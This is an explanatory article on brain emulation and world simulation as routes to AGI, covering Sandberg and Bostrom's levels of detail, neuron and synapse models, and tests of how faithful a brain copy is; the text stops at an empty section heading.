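# Simulating brains and worlds as a route to AGI, and how faithful the simulation must be

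## What does it mean to reach AGI by simulation?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in detail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. Nobody has a theory of intelligence complete enough to derive such a system from, so some researchers have proposed simulation instead. Human brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence. A computer that reproduced what a brain does, or the process by which brains came about, might therefore produce general intelligence too, even if its builders could not explain why.

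### Two routes

One route is to scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, build a software model from the scan, and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an Oxford technical report that set the terms for much of the later discussion, argue that this takes surprisingly little insight into how thought works. It requires a database of the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If some rhythm of activity across the brain matters for thinking and arises from the properties of single cells, a correct model of the cells will produce it whether or not anyone knew to look for it. The builders still need some understanding, because they have to decide which facts are relevant and recognise a working brain when they get one.

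The other route simulates a world. Evolution produced brains without anyone understanding them, so a computer might run something like evolution again, with artificial creatures competing in an artificial environment. A variant that needs less computing skips evolution and lets artificial agents learn by trial and error in a simulated world. The environment has to be faithful, at least in whatever ways made intelligence useful, but the resulting mind need not resemble a human brain. Copying a brain fails if the scan or the model leaves out something that thinking depends on, whereas simulating a world fails if the world is too simple to reward general intelligence, or if the search through possible minds takes more computing power than anyone has.

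Copying a brain could mean building a model that behaves and learns as people in general do, or one that reproduces a particular person, including their memories. AGI requires only the first, though popular accounts of "uploading" tend not to distinguish the two.

### Terms from neuroscience and computing

A neuron, or nerve cell, adds up signals from other neurons and sends out a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when the total passes a threshold. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses.

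In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes a connectome as a large table that gives the number of synapses from each neuron to each other neuron. The table does not record how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each cell responds electrically to its input. A connectome therefore constrains a model, but modellers have to guess, measure or fit the rest.

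Plasticity is the lasting or temporary change in synapses and wiring that learning and memory depend on. A model without it could react to the world but not learn from it. Embodiment means connecting a simulated brain to a real or virtual body that supplies its sensory input and carries out its actions.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these a computer performs per second. Earlier writers often used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The two units are not identical, but the difference hardly matters for rough comparisons with a brain.

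### Simulation and emulation

In everyday speech, a simulation is any computer model that imitates something. People who work on copying brains also use the word more narrowly, when they contrast simulation with emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between the two. A simulation in the narrow sense matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail.

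The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A program that lets a laptop run games written for an old console reproduces the console's processor and memory step by step, but ignores the currents in its transistors. This is emulation at a chosen level of detail, and nobody yet knows which level is right for brains.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation in symbols. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f once the model's states have been relabelled one for one.

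A brain model can't be expected to reproduce a brain's behavior exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with slightly different starting states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original brain might well have, even if the two didn't match exactly.

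Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on one person's diary can learn the statistical patterns of the text and produce new entries with the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, because it contains far too little information to determine the internal state of the diarist's brain.

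Even a lifelong record of a person's experiences and actions would not contain enough information to reconstruct their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a record would hold less than 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, while a brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. That leaves under two bits per synapse to specify both its strength and which two neurons it joins, out of some 10<sup>22</sup> possible pairs.

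Narrow simulation could still be useful for reaching AGI. A model that matched human performance on every task, including unfamiliar ones, would count as AGI however it worked inside. Emulation adds a reason to expect the match to hold in untested situations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that match human cognition only in inputs and outputs from systems that compute in the same way. Its example is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts them impressively well, but the paper still rates it as "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition, adding that a language model does not need to run the brain's algorithm.

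In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a label that can mislead. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. One of its main instruments is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygenation and flow and, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, cannot resolve individual neurons or single spikes. A model trained this way may predict brain signals very well, but it would be a simulation in the narrow sense, because the data do not show the cell-by-cell causes that an emulation has to reproduce.

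### From Turing to the 2008 roadmap

Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation, used the brain to estimate what such a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage then ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought 10<sup>9</sup> would probably be enough for the conversation test. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of a 1950 computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He was more concerned about programming, which he reckoned would take sixty people fifty years at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day.

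Turing's solution was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. Finding a good child program would take repeated attempts, and he compared the search to evolution: the program's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can choose a mutation to fix it. This is a version of the second route, with a teacher in place of a simulated world.

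Turing did not propose scanning a brain, but he gave a reason to doubt that its workings could be learned from behaviour alone. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one. The diary example faces the same difficulty.

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used the brain as evidence of how hard intelligence is to build, rather than as a standard for measuring machines. He argued that large brains and clever behaviour evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, so intelligence may be easier to build than people assume. He compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and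 early builders failed for lack of power. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times too weak.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought the computers of the day might be enough if programmed well.

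Moravec kept refining the number. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how it rose from 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the 1970s to 10<sup>13</sup> in the book *Mind Children* and 10<sup>14</sup> in its successor, *Robot*. The last figure starts from the retina, the best understood piece of nervous tissue. In Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the arithmetic runs as follows:

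- The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by about 2030. He assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina. His estimate is also for efficient code that does the same job as the tissue, and simulating the tissue cell by cell could take far more computing.

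Interest in actually copying brains developed alongside these estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually replacing brain cells. They credit the computer scientist Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, a 1989 report in which he predicted that a complete map of the brain's cellular connections was only a few decades away. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson analyzed how copyable minds might affect an economy.

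Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In it, they sorted possible brain models into eleven levels of detail, set out the project's assumptions, and asked what scanners and computers would need to do at each step. They called it a first draft. They also thought that brain emulation had one advantage over ordinary AI research because its goal was well defined, whereas AI in 2008 had no clear measure of how far off success was.

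### Why forecasters took it up

For people trying to predict AGI, the brain is first an existence proof. If one arrangement of matter is generally intelligent, then general intelligence is physically possible. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI systems, still uses this argument. It describes the brain as the only natural system with the higher abilities that people expect of AGI, and concludes that engineers should borrow parts of its design.

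In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made a stricter argument for the copying version. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if they do, there will be human-level AI. He concluded that human-level AI will arrive unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. Critics have denied each premise, some because they hold that no computer can do what a brain does, others because they doubt that an emulation would have a mind. Chalmers avoids the second objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which is also the measure that matters for AGI as defined above.

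Forecasts of when brain simulation will produce AGI are much weaker than the argument that it could. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2030 relied on an estimate of when a computer could simulate a whole human brain, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic.

The brain's second use is to set an upper bound on the computation AGI requires. Any method that is certain to work sets such a bound, however inefficient it is, because engineers would replace it only with something more efficient. For example, if running a brain copy took 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, AGI would need no more than that once someone had the right program. The bound depends on how faithful the copy must be. It is fairly low if a model can treat each neuron as a simple unit, but if the model has to track individual molecules, the bound is so high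 that it is almost useless for forecasting.

Evolution provides a similar bound. A blind process produced human intelligence, so capable engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom object in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that any beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it did so on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it was easy.

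### How things stand in late 2026

The most capable AI systems today are trained networks whose units are loosely modelled on neurons but far simpler. Their abilities come from training on large amounts of data, not from scanning a brain. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates "structural" AGI, which would replicate the brain's structure or an equivalent of it, from "functional" AGI, which would only match its functions across a wide range of tasks. Trained models already perform at human level on many professional and academic benchmarks and are moving towards functional AGI. Whether this leaves brain simulation any role is now disputed. Brain emulation remains a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on it, with meaningful progress confined to small animals. In September 2026, a new fruit fly connectome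 set off a wave of online videos showing virtual flies playing the video game Beat Saber or steering robots. Mineault examined the demos whose code he could find and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of those demos did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and could not play others.

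## What would count as a faithful enough copy of a brain?

Whether a copy of a brain is good enough depends on what it is for. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as a match with either the original person or typical brains, which are two different standards. More detail can bring a model closer to the original but also takes more data and computing, so builders have to decide what they need the copy to do.

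### Three targets

A project to copy a brain could aim for a model that performs human tasks, whatever goes on inside it. AGI requires only this ability. The project could also aim for a model that behaves like a typical human, which includes learning, forgetting and making mistakes roughly as people do. Or it could try to continue one particular person's memories and character.

Sandberg and Bostrom make similar distinctions in their list of success criteria. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn. An "individual" emulation's activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the emulation keeps most of that person's memories and skills. They list separately whether the model could do a human job, whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and they say it is not obvious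 how these relate to the other criteria.

Suppose a laboratory ruins some slices of a dead accountant's brain while scanning it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that software might have to fill large gaps with generic neurons and connections. The model might speak, reason and do a company's accounts well, and seem normal to strangers, but it could lack the accountant's memories of his or her children because the generic wiring contains nothing about them. Scattered errors could also matter. Linssen and Koene warn that synapses missing from the reconstruction could erase or distort memories, resembling amnesia for the years before the scan.

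The targets can also conflict. Linssen and Koene point out that a faithful copy of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic too. An engineer who only wanted a capable worker would remove the dyslexia, making the copy better at its job but less faithful.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their levels from a set that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the level before it and adds more.

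| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level functions, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
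| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those structures sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

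The kind of difficulty changes as the models get more detailed. To write a model at level 1, someone must already know what each part of the brain computes, and anyone who knew that could probably build an AI without copying a brain. At level 10 the physics is more familiar, but the builder needs the type and position of every molecule and an enormous amount of computing power.

### How the middle levels model a neuron

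Most large brain simulations use neuron models from levels 4 and 5. The simplest common one is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats a neuron as a single point with no branches. Its only variable is the voltage *u* across the cell's membrane. Input pushes the voltage up, and it leaks back towards a resting value:

τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*<sub>rest</sub>) + *R* *I*(*t*)

Here *I*(*t*) is the input current, *R* is the membrane's electrical resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets *u* to a lower value.

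In one example, the resting and reset voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady current drives the voltage towards *u*<sub>rest</sub> + *RI*. If *RI* is 15 millivolts, the voltage levels off at −55 and the neuron never fires. If *RI* is 30 millivolts, the voltage crosses the threshold after τ ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 45 times a second.

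Real neurons do more than this. Some fire in bursts, for example. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable, for recovery after a spike, and can reproduce bursts and many other firing patterns when modellers adjust its four parameters.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, published in 1952 and based on experiments with the squid's giant nerve fibre, explains the spike instead of inserting it by rule. It has separate equations for the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane, and for how they open and close as the voltage changes. The resulting currents determine the spike's shape and threshold.

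Added biological detail does not always reproduce more behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 comparison of neuron models. By Eugene Izhikevich's count in that comparison, his own model reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduced 19 and needed roughly a hundred times as much computation. But the Izhikevich model only imitates the pattern of spikes. A drug that blocks sodium channels has an obvious counterpart in the Hodgkin–Huxley model but not in Izhikevich's, so the difference between simulation and emulation applies even to a single cell.

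A neuron's input fibres, called dendrites, branch, and the voltage can differ from branch to branch. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and often its own ion channels, and calculates the current between neighbouring segments. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local response that a point model would miss. Detailed models can have thousands of compartments, though Zanichelli and colleagues think two to five may be enough in many situations. According to Linssen and Koene, the error grows gradually as modellers merge compartments, and there is no established rule for where to stop.

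Synapses need models too. The simplest model gives each synapse a fixed strength. Others let the strength rise or fall for a few seconds with repeated use, or add a learning rule that changes it for much longer. Under one such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when they fire in the opposite order.

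### Scale separation

Brain emulation relies on the hope that a model can include detail down to some level and ignore everything beneath it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and it holds when large, slow processes are not sensitive to the details of small, fast ones. For example, physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting their large-scale flow requires simulating the small scales too.

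A brain model might be able to replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how signals change the synapse, or replace individual molecules with concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and track only small columns of them. One reason for caution is that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so brains sometimes amplify very small events. Scale separation may still be possible, because a neuron is already large compared with a protein, and some of what the brain amplifies may be random noise that a model could replace with its own.

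Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if there is no level at which the scales separate, whole brain emulation is infeasible. If there is such a level, it may depend on what the emulation is meant to reproduce. For example, if some memories depended on molecular states inside particular synapses, a level 5 model might behave like a typical human but lack those memories.

Nobody knew in 2007 where the separation lay, so the workshop's organisers took an informal poll. Most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom give neither the vote count nor the wording of the question. They thank only thirteen participants, several of them philosophers, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more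 hopeful about it than most neuroscientists. The poll explains why the roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6, but it is weak evidence that those levels are enough.

A better way to find out which details matter would be to build a small model at the finest possible resolution, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose. Researchers would still have to decide which changes count.

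### The "minimal brain emulation"

A single ladder can't show that a model is detailed in one respect and crude in another. For example, a model might have a perfect wiring diagram but very simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore describe a model's inner workings along seven dimensions, and they define a "minimal brain emulation" as the least that a model needs to count as an emulation. The requirements in the last column follow *Research Report* (2025), the summary on the website of their State of Brain Emulation Report.

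| Dimension | Crudest version | Most detailed version | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Those of the whole body | Approximately all |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Some diversity |
| Plasticity | None | Connections that grow and disappear | Not listed |
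| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Multi-compartment neurons | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough for spikes |

The website also sets a slightly stricter threshold for a "whole brain". It requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full text requires 90% of neurons.

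The listed requirements omit plasticity and neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine change the way many neurons respond. A model that met only the minimum might therefore be unable to learn, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a human emulation without any synaptic change would be severely confused. It would hardly behave like a typical human and would probably fail at most jobs. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation meeting the minimum is not necessarily accurate. They judge accuracy separately, by how well the emulation's predictions match a real brain.

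They rate the outputs on four more dimensions: how complex the behaviour is, how much personality it shows, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, and whether learning lasts for seconds, days or years.

### Testing a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that a model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise is hard to put into practice. Researchers estimate the noise by repeating a trial, such as showing an animal the same pattern many times, and measuring how much the response varies. They can't do this for an event that happens only once. The direction of the errors also matters, because random noise tends to average out across many neurons, while small errors in the same direction add up. A model could keep every neuron within its normal range while the network drifted into a state that no real brain would enter.

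One of the most developed tests is *ZAPBench*, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025). It uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in a single larval zebrafish, made over about two hours. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail in response to moving patterns and other images. About once every 0.9 seconds, a microscope captured the glow of a protein that lights up when calcium enters an active neuron. A model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of this recording (Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as 10 seconds) and has to predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity.

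Lueckmann and colleagues used ZAPBench to compare several forecasting models with two naive guesses. One was that each neuron would continue at its recent average, and the other was that it would respond to an image as it usually did. The models mostly did better. But when they had only 4 seconds of input and had to predict 30 seconds ahead, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the guess based on the image. With 4 minutes of input, one of the simplest models did about as well as the most elaborate ones, even though it predicted each neuron only from that neuron's own past. A model in which neurons do not affect one another cannot be an emulation, so a competitive score on ZAPBench does not show that a model has captured what causes the activity.

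The scoring could even count against a good emulation. When the future is partly random, the forecast with the lowest average error lies in the middle of the possible outcomes. An emulation would instead produce one realistic future, with its own fluctuations, and would lose points because a different one occurred. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that average error is a very limited measure, and they suggest also testing whether the predicted activity is statistically realistic. They do not know how low a perfect model's error would be. The recording is also too slow to show the timing of single spikes, and a 30-second forecast is too short to test long-term memory.

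Zanichelli and colleagues would combine prediction with experiments that interfere with the brain. In optogenetics, researchers genetically modify neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They could switch on the same neurons in an animal and in its model, then compare what happens next. A model that had only learned which neurons tend to be active together should do badly, because the intervention breaks the usual pattern. However, the test covers only the stimulated neurons, and it is much easier to do in fish and flies than in people.

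In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should match a brain's behaviour and internal activity at least as closely as another brain does. This is a sensible standard for a model of a typical human, but it is too loose for a copy of one person because it allows the differences that distinguish people from each other.

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test, which compares only behaviour. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) applies the idea to learning. A machine with the same learning mechanisms and early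 surroundings as a newborn chick should develop the same ability to recognise objects.

Passing such a test would be good evidence of ability, but not of how the ability arises. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts "embodied digital twins", built mainly from behaviour, brain recordings and body measurements, with models built up from the brain's anatomy and biophysics. Either kind might pass. An accurate brain model could also fail because its simulated muscles were wrong.

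For copies of individual people, Linssen and Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, propose a large set of functional tests. Some compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes and how closely neurons synchronise. These can expose technical faults, such as the artificial synchrony that appears when a simulation's time steps are too long. Others are standard psychological tests, such as solving planning puzzles or naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. Personal tests would cover professional skills and specific memories. The aim is for the copy to match the original's results, including the poor ones.

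Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that a copy is faithful. There is no agreed set, and it is unclear what scores would be close enough. Researchers cannot yet interpret most spiking activity, so they may not know whether a mismatch between the copy and the original matters. Memory tests can sample only a tiny part of a person's life, and someone has to know the right answers. People also change, and Linssen and Koene expect that becoming software would alter a person's character and goals. They suggest testing the copy immediately after the transfer, before those changes become hard to tell apart from errors in the model.

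## Which biological details does human-level thinking depend on?

No simulated copy of a human brain exists to test, so researchers argue about what one would need to include. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as a central unresolved question. They write that the importance of gap junctions, particular proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators remains poorly understood, which makes it hard to decide what data to collect first. The importance of each detail depends on how badly a simulation goes wrong when its builders simplify that detail.

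### Computation in dendrites

Point neurons leave out the local responses in dendrites, which depend largely on NMDA receptors. These receptors sit at many excitatory synapses and pass much more current when the voltage around them is already high, so inputs that arrive together on one branch reinforce one another. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a human neuron whose upper dendrite fires when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. A single point neuron that only sums its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do this.

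In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure how much dendrites add. They started with a detailed computer model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in its dendrites. They fed it random patterns of synaptic input and recorded its voltage and spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the input alone.

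They did the same with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The cortical neuron took seven layers of 128 channels each, though the journal version of the paper (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. It scored 0.9911 on predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, one layer of 128 units did just as well.

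This is good evidence that a point neuron misses much of what a cortical cell computes, but weaker evidence about how large a brain simulation must be. The networks imitated another model, not a living cell, and Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since a better design might do the same with fewer parts.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) replaced the earlier network's stack of layers with a small unit that has about 20 internal memories, each fading at its own rate. This unit passed the same accuracy threshold with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with around 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000. But performance dropped sharply when Spieler and colleagues simplified the step that combines inputs nonlinearly,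 which suggests that this part of the dendrite's computation is hard to leave out.

Human neurons may need to be simulated in more detail than rat neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, used networks of one fixed size to imitate 24 model neurons. Half of these modelled human neurons and half modelled rat neurons, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. The worse the network imitated a neuron, the higher the neuron's complexity index, with a spike score of 0.999 giving a complexity of 0 and a score of 0.9 giving a complexity of 1. As the title indicates, the researchers attribute the added complexity of human neurons to the shape of their dendrites and the nonlinearity of their synapses. The index ranks neurons by complexity,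 but it does not measure how many parameters a model of a human neuron would need.

*Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (2018) provides evidence on the other side. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues adjusted the input to a detailed model of a smaller cortical neuron until activity in its dendrites resembled recordings from living mice, then drove the model with more than 800 synapses firing in lifelike patterns. A formula that summed the inputs and applied one nonlinear step to the total predicted the voltage at the cell body with over 90% accuracy. The cell's response to simpler input was a poor guide to its response to lifelike input. Changing the proportion of NMDA receptors greatly changed the response to an orderly burst of up to 40 inputs but made little difference under lifelike input, while another change to the same receptors mattered mainly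 under lifelike input.

The formula predicted voltage below the threshold for a spike, which is easier to predict than the exact timing of spikes. Whether the remaining error matters depends on what happens when thousands of such cells are connected. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a detailed model of 45,000 neurons in one layer of the mouse visual cortex. A drastically simplified version still did reasonably well on many measurements, although it matched real recordings less closely. The rules for which neurons connect to which were critical to the model's agreement with real brains.

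A simulation can go beyond point neurons without solving thousands of equations for every cell. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports that networks trained to imitate detailed neuron models ran more than a thousand times faster than conventional software in a circuit of 50 cells. These networks inherit any mistakes in the models they learned from. Still, it seems that a simulation can approximate dendrites with less computation, though it probably can't ignore them.

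### How precisely must a model know synaptic strengths?

A scan detailed enough to trace the brain's wiring also shows the size of each synapse, and modellers would like to infer its strength from that. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) tested whether this is possible by recording signals between pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then finding the same synapses under an electron microscope. Strength increased in proportion to size. They also found that a synapse can release several packets of neurotransmitter at once, contrary to the conventional view that it releases only one. Kevan Martin, one of the researchers, told the University of Zurich that synapses can therefore adjust their strength more dynamically than people had thought.

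Size is only a partial guide, because a synapse's average strength is the product of three quantities:

strength = *N* × *p* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of packets ready for release, *p* is the probability that each one is released when a spike arrives, and *q* is the receiving cell's response to one packet. An electron microscope can show how many packets are waiting at the membrane, but not how readily they would be released.

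Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, measured release at single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They used a protein that lights up when it meets the neurotransmitter glutamate. When release was generally unlikely, as it is near natural calcium levels, synapses differed in strength mainly because they differed in release probability, *p*. The number of packets mattered only when release was likely. At an intermediate calcium level, the chance that a spike released anything varied from 17% at one synapse to 99% at another.

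These results do not contradict those of Holler and colleagues, who studied a different part of the brain. Larger synapses also tend to have a higher release probability, according to *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, so size may carry some information about *p*. An estimate based on size could be right on average and still be far off for many individual synapses.

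An approximate copy of the brain's synapses might be good enough. At the lowest calcium level that Dürst and colleagues tested, the average synapse released glutamate in only 26% of trials, so a brain has to work with connections that often fail. According to a review of schizophrenia and autism, synapses also grow and shrink spontaneously, which has led some theorists to think that memories are stored in the pattern of connections across a network rather than in the exact size of each synapse. If memories survive these changes, they should also survive random errors of a similar size in a copy.

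### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Most neurotransmitters act briefly on the cell across the synapse, whereas neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can spread further. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, often act similarly. *Everything and More*, a critique of brain emulation by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), cites work by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder showing how strong these effects are. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or turn a whole circuit on or off. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and every synapse. One wiring diagram can therefore support several patterns of activity, and the chemistry determines which one occurs.

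A model of a human brain without neuromodulators would have trouble becoming alert, falling asleep or caring more about one outcome than another, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current models leave neuromodulation out.

A simulation probably doesn't need to follow every neuromodulator molecule. These chemicals usually act slowly compared with a spike, so a model might track one concentration for each small patch of tissue and use it to adjust every neuron there that has the right receptors. That would add little computation. But it is hard to find out which cells have which receptors, because electron microscopy reveals very little about a cell's molecules.

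### Gap junctions and glia

A gap junction is a set of pores that joins two neurons directly and lets current flow between them without any neurotransmitter. It helps groups of cells fire together. In a simple model, the current into cell *i* from cell *j* is

*I* = *g* (*V*<sub>j</sub> − *V*<sub>i</sub>)

where *V* is each cell's voltage and *g* is the conductance of the junction. This costs almost nothing to compute, so there is little reason to leave gap junctions out once someone has located them. Mandelbaum points out that wiring diagrams commonly omit them. No one knows how much worse a human model would think without them.

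Glia are the brain's other main class of cell, besides neurons. Some insulate nerve fibres, which makes spikes travel faster. Others, called astrocytes, clear away used neurotransmitter and help supply neurons with energy. A model can represent much of this without simulating any glia, by using the right signal delays and removing neurotransmitter at the right rate. It would have to simulate glia if they respond to neural activity and then alter synapses in ways that matter for thought, because fixed delays and rates can't represent a cell whose state keeps changing. Even then, glia might add only modestly to the computation, since signals within astrocytes typically take seconds and a model would not have to update them every fraction of a millisecond.

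### Firing rules and learning rules

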